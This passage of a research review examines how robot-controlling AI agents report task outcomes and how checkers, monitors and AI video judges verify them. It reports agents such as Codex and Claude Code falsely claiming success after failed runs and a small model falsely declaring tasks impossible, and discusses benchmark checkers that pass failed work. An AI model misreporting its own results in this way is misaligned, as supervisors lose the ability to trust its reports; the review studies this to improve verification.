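The judge also accepted 95.4% of Claude Code's true completions and 98.7% of Codex's. Its balanced accuracy was therefore about 0.83 on Claude Code's claims and 0.90 on Codex's. These figures cover 23 of the 30 tasks, and the judge would do worse on the full set. The researchers left out six tasks whose outcome is hard to see in a final picture, such as playing a tune on a xylophone, and one that neither agent completed.

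The Codex result is more informative because the agent and the judge were the same model, GPT-6 Astra. The model could recognize four out of five of these failures in pictures it had already received, but it had not recognized them while controlling the robot. Codex had not looked at the scene again before making 92.1% of the claims it made, compared with 69.7% for Claude Code.

In one run, Codex declared the task complete but also reported that "one blue domino fell during handling". The fallen domino broke the chain that the task required. A supervisor who read the whole report might have spotted the problem, but software that stored only the claim of success would have omitted the fallen domino.

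Using a second session to check the first takes little effort, but the check is not fully independent, because it relies on the same cameras and, in Codex's case, the same model. The second session missed some false claims, perhaps in some cases because the pictures did not show the failure.

### Why correct steps may not complete a task

Another possible remedy is to check each action as the robot performs it. Bai and colleagues used camera measurements and the robot's own readings to check grasps and placements. These checks matched 97.3% of human-verified labels for grasps and 80.0% for placements.

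Having the software report failed actions to the agent, or also retry them automatically, made little difference to how often the agent falsely claimed success. With neither feature, 16 of 60 runs failed, and the agent claimed success in 14 of those 16. When the software reported failed actions, 16 runs failed again, and the agent claimed success in 13. When the software also retried them, 20 runs failed, and the agent claimed success in 15. The paper reports that the share of failed runs in which the agent claimed success fell from 87.5% to 75.0%, which is correct, but the number of false claims rose from 14 to 15. The retries rarely worked, and only 2 of 32 corrections recovered a failed grasp. Differences of one or two runs could be due to chance.

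Part of the problem is that errors in the checks add up. If each placement check is right 80% of the time and the errors are unrelated, all four checks in a task with four placements will be right only 41% of the time. But even perfect checks would miss some failures, because a task can require more than a list of correct actions:

- The objects may have to stand in the right relation to each other. Every domino can be upright while one gap is too wide for the chain to fall.
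- A later movement can undo an earlier one. In a chess task, Codex reported that a failed wrist rotation had disturbed two nearby pawns.
- The agent may perform the wrong action well, for example by placing the wrong object neatly on the stand.

*CodeActionBench* has similar cases. Of its 491 failed attempts, 89 had reached at least one intermediate goal along the way.

### Why the rates differ between benchmarks

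The false claim rates in *CodeActionBench* are much lower. It has 25 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, and each of nine combinations of model and control software tried every task three times. These are the results for the failed attempts of the three strongest combinations:

| Model and control software | Failed attempts | Claimed success | Reported failure | Made no claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
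| GPT-6 Astra with Codex | 20 | 3 (15.0%) | 14 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 with the benchmark's own software | 38 | 13 (34.2%) | 14 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code | 41 | 11 (26.8%) | 12 | 18 |

Some of the gap arises because an agent that reaches its limit on tool calls or simulated time has no chance to make a false claim. Excluding those attempts, the two Claude combinations claimed success in 48% of their failures. Across all nine combinations, 345 of the 491 failed attempts ended without a claim, and the agents claimed success in 74 of the other 146, about half. A benchmark with tight limits can therefore have a low rate of false claims even if its agents judge their own work poorly.

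This does not explain the results for GPT-6 Astra with Codex, which was tested in both studies. It claimed success after 70.9% of its failures in one study and 15.0% in the other, where only three claims were missing. The 15.0% figure is based on just 20 failures, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce such a gap.

The way an agent has to end a run may affect whether it admits failure. In *CodeActionBench*, the instructions tell the agent to call the same function when it has finished and when it cannot continue, and to mark the claim true or false. In the benchmark by Bai and colleagues, declaring completion and giving up are separate commands. An agent with a nearly complete result may be more willing to mark a claim false than to give up. This is a guess, because the tasks, robots and sensor data also differ, and neither study tested the form of the report on its own.

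Chen and colleagues show that a false claim rate can also mislead when a model rarely reports anything. They tested 20 models, most of them older or smaller than those above, on 1,000 simulated household tasks. Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal almost equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of runs. But Doubao-Seed-1.8 both reached the goal and reported correctly in 37.1% of runs, compared with 17.4% for InternVL3.5-38B. InternVL3.5-38B made only 49 false claims of success, but it sent no report in 201 of the 399 runs in which it reached the goal. Claude Sonnet 4 had the opposite problem, with false reports in 69.9% of all its runs.

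### Misjudgment or a habit

An agent might falsely claim success because it has misread the scene, or because it ends with a success report whatever the scene looks like. Better cameras might help with the first problem, and a different way of ending the task might help with the second.

Some of the evidence from Chen and colleagues suggests that agents claim success out of habit. For the ten models they analyzed most closely, between 65% and 88% of the false claims of success came when the agent had made no measurable progress, meaning it had not moved closer to its target or changed anything relevant. One small model, RoboBrain2.5-4B, answered only "success" or "fail" even when the task was to report whether an appliance was on or off, so it got every such task wrong.

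Other results suggest that some false reports come from misjudgment. Some tasks required only a report on whether an object was open or closed, or on or off, so a habit of reporting "success" could not explain a wrong answer. When shown the same closed microwave, GPT-5.4 correctly reported that it was closed, but Doubao-Seed-1.8 reported that it was open. In another test, the researchers told the agents when an object was out of reach or an obstacle had blocked their path. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, so some of its false reports probably came from not knowing that an action had failed. But it did not become much better at the tasks, and more of its runs ended without any report.

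Chen and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate the two causes with their data. The second look at Codex's pictures narrows the question a little, because it shows that the model could see most of the failures when asked directly. The agent may still not have checked for failure during the run, or it may have tended to report success regardless. Researchers could test this by asking the agent the judge's question in its own session, just before it ends the run, but none of the three studies reports doing so.

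The way researchers score agents could also encourage false claims. Chen and colleagues give an agent a benchmark success score of zero whenever it fails a task with a goal to reach, whatever it reports. A developer who trained an agent on this score alone would not penalize it for claiming success after a failure.

### False claims that a task is impossible

Agents also make the opposite mistake and report a fault in their surroundings when the error was their own. *Skeptic* (Sun, Deng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that wrote and revised programs for a simulated robot. In one run, the gripper closed on empty air next to a drawer handle, and the control software returned an accurate message that the gripper had closed. The agent concluded that the drawer was mechanically blocked, and the coordinating agent then abandoned a second task involving the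 same drawer. A supervisor who believed the report might send someone to repair a drawer that works.

Sun and colleagues gave the agent an event log that records the effect of each action and labels each entry as a robot reading, a camera observation or an inference. In one example, the log lists the gripper's jaws closing to 4.0 mm as a robot reading, no surface between the finger pads as a camera observation, and "no object detected between the pads" as an inference. The agent can reject the inference and still use the measurements. In the drawer task, the log showed that the gripper had closed on nothing, and the agent changed its grip and completed the task.

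The researchers checked the agents' reports on 60 tasks and counted a claim of impossibility as false if any of the systems they compared reached 80% success on that task. With the original method, the agents declared an average of 21 tasks impossible, 19.5 of them falsely. With the event log and a stricter rule for which lessons the agents could save, the averages fell to 10.5 claims and 8.5 false ones. Most of the improvement came from the log, since the stricter rule alone left 16 false claims. Even with both changes, this model's claims of impossibility deserved little trust, because about four in five were false.

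Removing the false claims did not solve the problem either. On seven tasks that the model had always failed, the researchers rewrote or deleted its claims of impossibility and required it to try three different strategies. It succeeded in 9 of 350 runs. When they gave it strategies from a stronger model, it succeeded in 342 of 350. The tasks were possible, but the model rarely found a working strategy by itself. All these results come from one model in simulation.

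### Writing an account from the trace

Instead of asking the agent what it did, software can write an account from the recorded data, or trace. This usually takes four steps.

1. The recorder stores the trace, which contains commands, sensor readings and images with their times.
2. Event extraction turns the readings into statements such as "the gripper closed on an object". A program can do this with fixed rules, or an AI model can interpret the images.
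3. A summary selects the events that matter and puts them into sentences.
4. Links connect each sentence to the entries behind it, so that a reader can check them.

An early example is REFLECT, which Liu, Bahety and Song presented in 2023. According to Sun and colleagues, REFLECT summarized data from a robot's different sensors at several levels of detail, then used the summaries to explain failures and plan corrections.

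RobAuditor goes further by judging whether a robot's steps succeeded. *Open, Reproducible and Trustworthy Robot-Based Experiments with Virtual Labs* (Alt, Picklum and colleagues, 2025) describes how it turns a trace into a structured account, using a fixed vocabulary of objects, actions and their relations. When a user asks whether a step succeeded, during or after the task, RobAuditor picks a set of small programs suited to the question. Each returns a yes-or-no decision, a confidence level and an explanation, and sometimes a recovery plan. RobAuditor combines these answers and writes an audit trail. Its test case was checking products for sterility, where a missing step can invalidate the result. Alt and colleagues explain the design but leave its evaluation to a separate paper.

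The wider system also records what the robot believed at each point, which can help explain a bad decision. These beliefs may be wrong, so they are not the "ground-truth evidence" that Alt and colleagues write robot traces can provide. The system also uses general knowledge, such as the rule that a container must be open before pouring. Such rules can fill gaps sensibly, but they can also add events that never happened. If a trace contains pouring but no opening, software might infer that the robot opened the container when it actually poured liquid over a closed lid.

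*RegenHarness* (2026) gives a practical example of linking back. Someone asks a robot by voice to check a storage area. The robot drives there, turns in steps, saves eight pictures and reports aloud what it found. The pictures have capture times and checksums, so a person can look at what the robot saw instead of relying on the spoken report.

Other systems answer questions about what a robot has seen. *New AI Framework Helps Robots Answer Spatiotemporal Questions* (Nandi, 2026) describes DAAAM, which builds a three-dimensional map of a place and keeps a history of the objects in it. It tracks objects through the video, selects a few good views and has an AI model describe them in detail. When someone asks "where did you last see the red screwdriver?", an agent searches the map and the descriptions for the answer. On 210 questions, DAAAM did better than earlier systems, especially on long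 recordings and questions about time.

An answer from such a system depends on several interpretations. The description may be wrong, and because the software merges sightings with similar shapes and features, it could mistake two screwdrivers for one. An answer is much easier to check if it comes with the original video frame and its time. The date of the last sighting doesn't show where the screwdriver is now.

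### A faithful summary and an unfaithful one

This invented trace follows a robot that has to put a computer mouse on a stand.

| Entry | Time | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 s | Command | Close the gripper |
| 2 | 10.6 s | Robot reading | Fingers stopped 58 mm apart |
| 3 | 10.7 s | Camera | Mouse between the fingers |
| 4 | 13.0 s | Robot reading | Hand above the stand |
| 5 | 14.0 s | Command | Open the gripper |
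| 6 | 14.4 s | Robot reading | Fingers 58 mm apart |
| 7 | 14.5 s | Controller | Run ended |

A faithful summary would be: "The robot grasped the mouse (2, 3) and moved its hand above the stand (4). The controller sent the open command (5), but the fingers still had not moved 0.4 seconds later (6), just before the run ended (7). There is no evidence that the robot released the mouse."

An unfaithful summary would be: "The robot grasped the mouse (2, 3), carried it to the stand (4) and placed it there (5)." This is shorter and sounds more confident, but it adds an event, the placing of the mouse. Entry 5 is only a command, and entry 6 suggests that the mouse was still in the gripper.

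Every step in the false sentence has a working link, so a program that checked only whether the cited entries exist would accept it. To catch the error, a reader has to open entry 5 and notice that it is a command. Labels like those of Sun and colleagues make this easier, and software could reject any sentence about a physical outcome that cites only commands.

Links also don't show what a summary leaves out. If the hand had knocked over a cup at 12 seconds, the first summary could omit this and every sentence in it would still have support. To find omissions, someone has to check the list of extracted events against the summary. This works only if the extraction step detected that the cup was knocked over. A summary can also accurately reflect a trace that is itself wrong.

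An unfaithful account can also affect later checks. *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI judge receives frames from a robot video and a written log. In one version of the log, the robot is described as making progress, and in another as losing ground. A third version covers only how the frames were recorded. According to the paper's title, the logs sway the judges, even though the judges also see the frames.

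In *RoboAuto* (2026), one AI model writes robot programs and another audits them. To limit the programming model's influence on the audit, the system's instructions tell the auditor not to read that model's own measurements and to write a factual, chronological account of each video. The auditor does receive the simulator's result showing whether the task succeeded, which helps it look for the step that failed. With a physical robot, no such result is available unless a person or another system has already checked the outcome.

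## Checking measured states against written rules

In simulated tests, a short program written before the run usually determines whether the robot did its task. The program takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time on the same data, and doesn't rely on what the AI agent reported. But it checks only the conditions its programmer thought to include.

### How a program reaches a verdict

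Song and colleagues divide a checker's work into three steps: measuring quantities, testing conditions on them, and deciding when the verdict becomes final.

Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GuideFetch*, describe a detailed example. In simulation, a four-legged robot with an arm has to pick up a small object with a handle and deliver it. Before the robot may carry the object away, the checker requires:

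- contact on both sides of the object;
- a rise of at least 30 mm;
- a one-second hold in which the object stays at least 20 mm up, tilts no more than 17° and keeps contact on both sides in at least 80% of the readings, including the last.

An AI model planned the missions, and all 180 of its plans passed a check of their format and of which robot was assigned each task. But the robots completed only 72 of 90 missions under one schedule and 71 of 90 under another. All 37 failures happened while the robot was gripping or holding the object. In 15 of them, the gripper still touched both sides of the object at the end, but the object had tilted too far. A person might have accepted some of these 15 attempts because the object was an empty dummy weighing about 5 grams, although the tilt would matter for a full cup of coffee.

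After the hold, the simulator moves the object together with the hand, so the robot cannot drop it. A verdict of "delivered" is therefore no evidence that the robot can carry anything.

The result can also depend on when the state is checked. *OpenRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, counts a run as a success if the conditions hold at any step, even if the scene changes afterwards. A robot that puts a mouse on a stand and then knocks it off succeeds under this rule, but fails under one based only on the final state. The better rule depends on the instruction. "Ring the bell" is complete once the bell has rung, while "put the mouse on the stand" presumably means the mouse should stay there.

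### Rules over the whole run

A rule that checks only the final state ignores how the object got there. In *Faster and Better?*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared a policy, which is a program that turns a robot's observations into actions, with faster versions of the same policy. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. In one run, it knocked the bottle off the table without ever grasping it, and the bottle rolled into the region that the checker accepts. The researchers added a rule that the gripper must be above the bin shortly before the bottle falls. One faster version's success rate then dropped from 28% to 22%, below the original's, which stayed at 24%.

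Temporal logic is a formal language for rules of this kind, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". One rule from Huang, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *SafeManip*, is that whenever the robot grasps an object, the grasp must stay stable until release. Software converts the rule into an automaton, a small machine with a few states that reads the run one time step at a time:

1. The automaton starts in a "waiting" state and stays there while the gripper is empty.
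2. When a grasp begins, it moves to "holding".
3. If the robot releases the object from a stable grasp, it returns to "waiting".
4. If the grasp becomes unstable before the release, it moves to "violated" and stays there.

A run obeys the rule only if it ends in the "waiting" state. If the mouse is still in the gripper at the end, the run ends in "holding" and fails, provided the automaton uses contact, not the command to open, to detect a release.

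If the automaton stayed in a "violated" state permanently, it would miss any later violations. Huang and colleagues therefore reset it once the robot has recovered, so they can count violations and time each one. Across seven policies, they found violations even in successful runs, and the policies that completed more tasks were not necessarily safer. *MANIGUARD* (2026), another set of simulated safety tests, also assesses safety separately from task completion. Its monitor never intervenes, and the robot can still complete the task after breaking a safety rule.

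### The satisfaction margin

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close the robot came to the limit. Signal temporal logic applies "always" and "eventually" to measured numbers over stated periods, and it gives each rule a satisfaction margin. The margin is positive if the run obeys the rule and negative if it breaks it. Wan and colleagues use the example of a gripper that must close within 0.25 m of a table. If *d* is its distance from the table when it closes, then

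margin = 0.25 − *d*.

Closing at 0.10 m gives +0.15, and closing at 0.30 m gives −0.05.

Rules over time combine the margins of single readings. In *Optimizing Demonstrated Robot Manipulation Skills for Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022), "always" takes the smallest margin in the period and "eventually" takes the largest. Where two conditions must both hold, the smaller margin counts. Suppose the gripper has to stay within 0.25 m of the table for four seconds:

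| Time | Distance from table | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.10 m | +0.15 |
| 2 s | 0.18 m | +0.07 |
| 3 s | 0.27 m | −0.02 |
| 4 s | 0.20 m | +0.05 |

The margin for "always within 0.25 m" is −0.02 m, so the rule is broken; a single reading over 0.25 m is enough to break it. The margin for "within 0.25 m at some point" is +0.15 m, so that rule is met.

Margins help show how far to trust a verdict. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021) describes the margin as the amount of noise a signal can have before the verdict changes. If distance readings can be wrong by up to 0.02 m, the error could change a verdict with a margin of +0.01 m but not one with a margin of +0.15 m.

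However, a larger margin does not mean better work. A gripper that closes at 0.05 m has a larger margin than one that closes at 0.20 m, although both obey the rule. And if a rule combines a distance in meters with a tilt in degrees, the size of the smaller margin depends on the units, so only its sign is meaningful.

### An audit of three benchmarks

Developers often test a checker on demonstrations by a scripted expert, which shows only that the checker accepts one correct way of doing the task. A trained policy may stop halfway or find another way. In November 2026, Song and colleagues published an audit of 142 tasks from three simulated benchmarks, RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. Their system, SimAudit, looks for situations that the expert never produces. It works in four stages:

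1. **Read.** An AI agent writes down what the instruction requires, using the instruction alone. It then writes down what the checker accepts, using the code alone.
2. **Guess.** The agent proposes up to four situations per task in which the two would disagree, and predicts the checker's verdict in each.
3. **Stage.** The agent writes a short program that creates the situation in the simulator, with real robot movements where possible, and runs the unmodified checker.
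4. **Review.** A separate model looks at pictures from several angles and decides whether the checker's verdict is wrong and whether the situation could really arise.

The agent proposed 568 situations, and in 183 of them the checker returned the predicted verdict. After review and removal of duplicates, 61 defects in 49 tasks remained. Of these, 40 were false successes and 21 were missed successes. Two people examined all 61 and agreed with every one.

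Of the 91 candidates from RoboTwin 2.0 that reached the review, 37 failed because the situation could arise only if a program moved an object directly into place. Another 19 failed because the pictures contradicted the agent's claim or showed a reasonable success. People found no real defects in a sample of 50 rejected candidates. The total of 61 is a minimum because the agent tried at most four ideas per task.

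Song and colleagues assign each defect one of five causes:

| Cause | Example | False successes | Missed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing condition: the checker omits something the instruction requires | Lifting a bottle counts as shaking it | 17 | 0 |
| Unstated requirement: the checker adds something the instruction does not mention | A digit 8 fails after a half turn, although it looks the same | 0 | 15 |
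| Proxy signal: the checker reads an indirect signal | A command to open the gripper counts as a release | 10 | 6 |
| Loose geometry: the accepted region is too large | A straw lying across the rim of a cup counts as inside it | 10 | 0 |
| Transient success: the checker accepts a state that does not last | A stack of blocks counts while it is toppling | 3 | 0 |

The benchmarks err in different directions, so no single correction would fix simulated success rates in general. In RoboCasa365, 17 of 18 defects were false successes, while in RoboDojo 9 of 12 were missed successes. RoboTwin 2.0 had 20 false successes and 11 missed successes.

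RoboTwin 2.0's checker wrongly passed the mouse held 21 cm above its stand because it relies on a proxy signal. It treats a gripper as open when the last command is above 0.8, and the run ends before the fingers have had time to move. The same signal also causes missed successes. In one task, a cup stood on its coaster and the arm had moved away, but the checker returned "failure" because the last command was 0.7.

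In ten of the RoboTwin defects, the checker recorded a success while the object was still in the gripper. When the researchers let those runs continue, the object ended up in the right place every time. The verdict came too early but would have been correct if the robot went on to let go, and the checker would have recorded the same success if the robot had stopped while still holding the object.

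### Repairing the checkers

Song and colleagues repaired the checkers in the same order as the three steps. They first replaced the gripper command with the measured contact force between the fingers and the object, so the mouse above the stand now fails the check.

Next, they matched the conditions to the instruction by adding what was missing, such as a test that the bottle was shaken, and removing whatever the instruction did not mention.

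Finally, the conditions had to hold for one second. The repaired checker rejects a staged stack of three overlapping blocks that passed the original checker but began to fall within 60 milliseconds.

The repaired checkers still accepted all 1,233 expert runs used to test them. The researchers then applied both versions to the same runs by publicly released policies. These are the results for one policy from each benchmark:

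| Policy and benchmark | Success rate, original checker | Success rate, repaired checker | Runs with a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 on RoboTwin 2.0 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 5.6% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 on RoboCasa365 | 38.2% | 34.8% | 6.1% |
| VPP on RoboDojo | 30.0% | 39.1% | 9.1% |

The 9.1% for VPP is the highest of any policy, but it amounts to ten runs out of 110. On RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo, the researchers rescored only tasks with known defects, so the share of changed verdicts across a whole benchmark would probably be lower. On RoboTwin 2.0, they rescored all 50 tasks, and between 3.1% and 5.6% of verdicts changed. For π0.5, the success rate moved by less than the share of changed verdicts because some corrections raised it and others lowered it.

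The policies kept their rankings on all three benchmarks, but results on single tasks changed a lot. In a task where the robot had to press a bell, the original checker accepted contacts that the simulator reported across an air gap of up to 2 cm. With the repaired checker, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20%, while LingBot-VA kept all its successes. Someone using the original scores to choose a policy for pressing buttons would have chosen badly.

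An earlier manual audit by Chen, Zhou and colleagues found 22 bugs and four design limitations in seven benchmarks. Fixing the bugs raised one policy's score on a single task by 52.8 percentage points and moved it from last place to first. Some bugs were in the scene setup. In RoboCasa, an object's starting counter could also be its destination, so the task was complete before the robot moved.

### Estimates in place of the true state

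All the checkers above read exact values from a simulator, but on a real robot they would have only estimates from sensors. Wan and colleagues write that this limits simple tests of an object's final position to simulation, and that AI models that judge images have become the default on real robots. Even the repaired contact test would need a force or touch sensor on a real gripper.

When a position is estimated, checking it against an exact limit gives an uncertain result. In tests on 100 images, the camera system used by Bai and colleagues detected 93% of objects and located them with errors of 0.5 to 0.7 cm. Suppose such errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.6 cm, and an object must be within 3 cm of a stand. If the cameras put it at 2.7 cm, it is half a standard deviation inside the limit, and there is roughly a 31% chance that it is actually outside. If they put it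 at 1.2 cm, the chance is about 0.1%. The review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) explains that when there is random noise, the rules or guarantees themselves need to be stated in terms of probabilities.

Rules over a whole run are especially sensitive to noise. If each reading has a 1% chance of wrongly showing a violation, and the errors are independent, then an "always" rule over 100 readings has a

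1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

chance of reporting a violation that never happened. A checker that accepts success at any step has the opposite problem. If each reading has a 1% chance of wrongly showing success, a failed run of 100 readings has a 63% chance of passing. Requiring several good readings in a row nearly removes this second error, as long as the noise is random.

### Consistent checkers that test the wrong thing

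AI agents can now write checkers, and software can test whether those checkers are internally consistent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), Holiday Robotics' system for simulating factory work, shows that such tests reveal little about whether a checker measures the right thing. In one task, a robot has to move a tote (a storage box) from a pallet to a conveyor and place it upright, which the developers define as a tilt of at most 10°.

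The system tests each new checker in three ways. A static test examines the checker's definitions for errors. A reset test simulates four seconds without any robot action, to confirm that the objects start where the checker expects them. An idle test simulates a full run in which the robot does nothing, and rejects the checker if it counts any work as done.

These tests catch some mistakes but miss others. When the developers widened the starting area to cover the whole hall, the checker counted four jobs as completed for an idle robot, and the idle test rejected the checker. But the checker passed all three tests when they changed the permitted tilt from 10° to 45°, which would count a tote leaning at 40° as upright, or to 1°, which would not count one leaning at 2°. The tests could not detect either change because none of them specified the tilt the developers wanted.

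In a further experiment, four AI models each wrote three checkers for this task. At first, 6 of the 12 checkers passed the tests. When the models received the test results and could revise their work, all 12 passed. The developers also ran the checkers on 15 recordings with known outcomes (4 successes and 11 failures), which gave 180 verdicts. The same 21 verdicts were wrong before and after the revisions.

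The three checkers from one model, GPT-6 Luna, passed the consistency tests at the first attempt but rejected every recording, including all the successes. Their balanced accuracy was therefore 0.50, no better than guessing.

Results were better in another version of the experiment, where the models first asked what completes the job and how much tilt is acceptable. One of the 12 attempts produced no working checker, but the checkers from the other 11 gave the right verdict on every recording. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers a single task and another AI model answered the questions. That model had a full description of what the task required, which a real customer may never have written down.

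Holiday Robotics also tested the checkers for six of its seven benchmark tasks on 32 scripted runs, having decided the correct verdicts in advance. The runs exposed a fault that the static and reset tests had missed. The checker recorded a violation if the robot dipped an item back into the starting area while carrying it. After a repair, all 32 verdicts were correct.

A checker cannot test conditions that the simulator does not model. In another task, the robot must fill a beaker from a spout, but the simulation contains no liquid. The checker counts the beaker as full once it has stood upright under the spout for three seconds with the valve open. In a real laboratory, a checker with the same rule would report a full beaker even if the spout was blocked.

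## AI judges that watch the recording

Developers increasingly check a physical robot's work by giving the recording to a vision-language model and asking whether the robot succeeded. They can use the same model for any task that a person can describe in a sentence, without writing new rules for each one.

### How a judge reaches a verdict

Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes a typical judge:

1. Software takes ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera's video, plus the last frame from any other camera.
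2. A prompt combines the frames, in order, with the robot's instruction. It explains that a dropped object, a wrong placement or an unfinished attempt counts as a failure.
3. The model assigns a score, *z*, to each of two possible answers, "true" and "false".
4. Software converts the scores into a probability of success, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*z*_true − *z*_false)/*T*)). The constant *T*, here 0.9, adjusts how confident the judge is. A probability of at least 0.5 counts as a success.

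Other judges write out their reasoning before they answer, or grade progress on a scale. All of them depend on what the frames show. Ten frames from a 30-second video can miss a brief event, just as a log with a low sampling rate can.

AI judges sometimes make mistakes even when the video clearly shows what happened. *RoboReward*, a 2026 study of such judges, gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics. In one, a robot was still holding a toy monkey above a towel when the video ended, but the model gave it a perfect 5 out of 5. In another, a robot pulled a drawer open, but the model gave it only 2.

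### Monitors that read the policy's own signals

Other monitors read signals from inside the policy that moves the robot. SAFE feeds the policy's internal activations to a small predictor, which returns a failure score while the robot is still moving. FIPER measures how unusual the camera input is and how uncertain the policy's planned actions are. Sentinel checks whether successive plans agree and uses a vision-language model to check for progress.

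Many of these monitors use conformal prediction to set the threshold for raising an alarm. In a simple version, developers record 99 successful runs, note the highest failure score in each, and set the threshold at the 95th lowest of those scores. A new successful run under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of setting off the alarm. The method provides no such limit on missed failures. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) points out that monitors of this kind become less accurate with clutter, different lighting, new objects or reworded instructions.

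An internal monitor can stop a robot before it does damage, which a judge of finished recordings cannot do. But the monitor works only with the policy its developers built it for, and it measures whether the behavior looks normal for that policy.

### How often the judges are right

FailBench tests judges on recordings from many laboratories. It contains 2,197 attempts, of which 1,176 failed, from 14 public sources (12 with real robots and two simulated). Three quarters of the failures happened naturally. People staged the others or created them by editing recordings. The correct answers are the labels each source supplied. The researchers inspected about a quarter of the attempts and replaced any whose label was wrong or ambiguous.

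They tested 13 judges, most of them on video or on 32 frames per clip. The scores below are balanced accuracy averaged over 13 of the 14 sources, excluding one that contains only failures.

| Kind of judge | Mean balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Gemini 3 Flash 0.77; Gemma-4-31B-it 0.75; Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking 0.69; GPT-4o 0.69; Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking 0.65; Qwen3-VL-2B-Thinking 0.53 |
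| Models trained for robot work | Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 0.61; HY-Embodied-0.5 0.54 |
| Specialized failure detectors | Guardian 0.63; RoboReward-8B 0.62; ViFailback-8B 0.59; RoboFAC-7B 0.51; FailSense-Calvin-3B 0.50 |

Scores varied greatly between sources. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one set of staged errors but only 0.60 on a set where robots assembled parts on a board. No judge scored above 0.60 on assembly in the main test, and the average was 0.52, barely above guessing. In later runs with different settings, Gemma scored 0.61, and 0.65 when software blacked out the irrelevant part of the picture.

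Navasardyan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of evidence each task requires. Judges do well when an object's visible motion shows whether the task succeeded, for example when the robot moves the wrong object. They do badly when success depends on contact, such as whether a peg is fully seated or the gripper has closed on anything. The assembly scores fit this explanation, but the only other evidence is the researchers' informal reading of a small share of the errors. Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, which might have revealed contact, but the judges received only pictures.

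### A bias toward success

In the errors the researchers read, Gemma tended to judge doubtful cases as successes. One robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl was empty in every later frame. Gemma still wrote in its reasoning that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. In another case, some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras showed them on the table. Gemma received all three views and answered "success".

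Some judges err in the opposite direction, mistaking successes for failures. RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B labeled nearly everything a failure. *OSCAR* (2026), which presents a model for generating robot videos, tested its judge on 100 real clips, half of them successes. The judge correctly identified 90% of the failures but only 66% of the successes.

Gemma wrote longer reasoning when it was wrong (1,868 characters on average) than when it was right (1,464). Navasardyan and colleagues conclude that more reasoning effort does not remove the bias, but this comparison cannot establish that, because hard cases may lead to both longer reasoning and more errors. Some evidence also suggests that reasoning helps when a judge has been trained for it. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to describe what had changed in a video before estimating progress. A version without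 the descriptions gave flatter and noisier scores, and robots learned less from it.

Training a model specifically to detect robot failures did not help on FailBench. All five specialized detectors scored below the general models their developers had started from, though two of the gaps were negligible. Guardian scored 0.627 against its base model's 0.629, while ViFailback-8B scored 0.587 against 0.675. RoboFAC-7B scored much lower on FailBench than its published accuracy of 80.6%, which came from a test set where 79.7% of the examples were failures. On FailBench's balanced sample from the same source, it recognized all 30 failures but only 2 of the 30 successes.

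Cropping the picture raised scores slightly. One model drew a rectangle around the area needed to judge the outcome, and a judge received only that area. With Gemini 3 Flash in both roles, the mean score rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 others wrong. It helped most in simulated scenes where the important object was small (0.69 to 0.80), but lowered the score on a bin-picking task (0.92 to 0.87).

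A majority vote of the three best judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone. If their errors were unrelated and each judge were equally accurate on both outcomes, the vote would have scored roughly 0.83. The judges evidently share some errors, so their three verdicts provide less evidence than three independent ones would.

### Newer models

Stronger models than those in FailBench were available by late 2026. Chen tested four of them, along with RoboJev-27B, a judge trained on about 52,600 robot recordings, and the model RoboJev was built from. The first of the two test sets shows one type of arm, the SO-101. The second comes from laboratories and robots that were not in RoboJev's robot training data.

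| Judge | Main-camera frames | SO-101 arm, 268 runs | Other labs and robots, 459 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 0.933 | 0.778 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 0.928 | 0.791 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 0.919 | 0.739 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 0.925 | 0.744 |
| RoboJev-27B | 10 | 0.952 | 0.782 |
| JEV-27B-VL, its starting model | 10 | 0.881 | 0.794 |

The SO-101 recordings come from ArmnetBench, which FailBench also uses. On FailBench's selection of these recordings, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma scored 0.78, so the newer models are probably better at this kind of video, though the two studies chose different runs and camera views. The other test set shows no such progress. It appears to come from the same collection as another FailBench source, on which Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83. However, FailBench's selection from that collection left out partly completed attempts, which are hard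 to classify, and Gemini received whole videos instead of four frames.

Training on the SO-101 robot arm made RoboJev better at judging that arm but not other robots. Its probabilities differed from the observed success rates by an average of about 3 percentage points on the SO-101 and about 15 on the other robots. A company that tests a judge only on its own recordings could easily expect too much of it after buying a different robot.

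Some recordings do not show whether the task succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 videos from public collections, and 65 were too unclear to count as a success or a failure. On the other 135, RoboJev and the four newer models were right 93% to 94% of the time. That accuracy does not apply to the 65 unclear videos, where a judge that must answer yes or no has to guess.

### Why most alarms can be false

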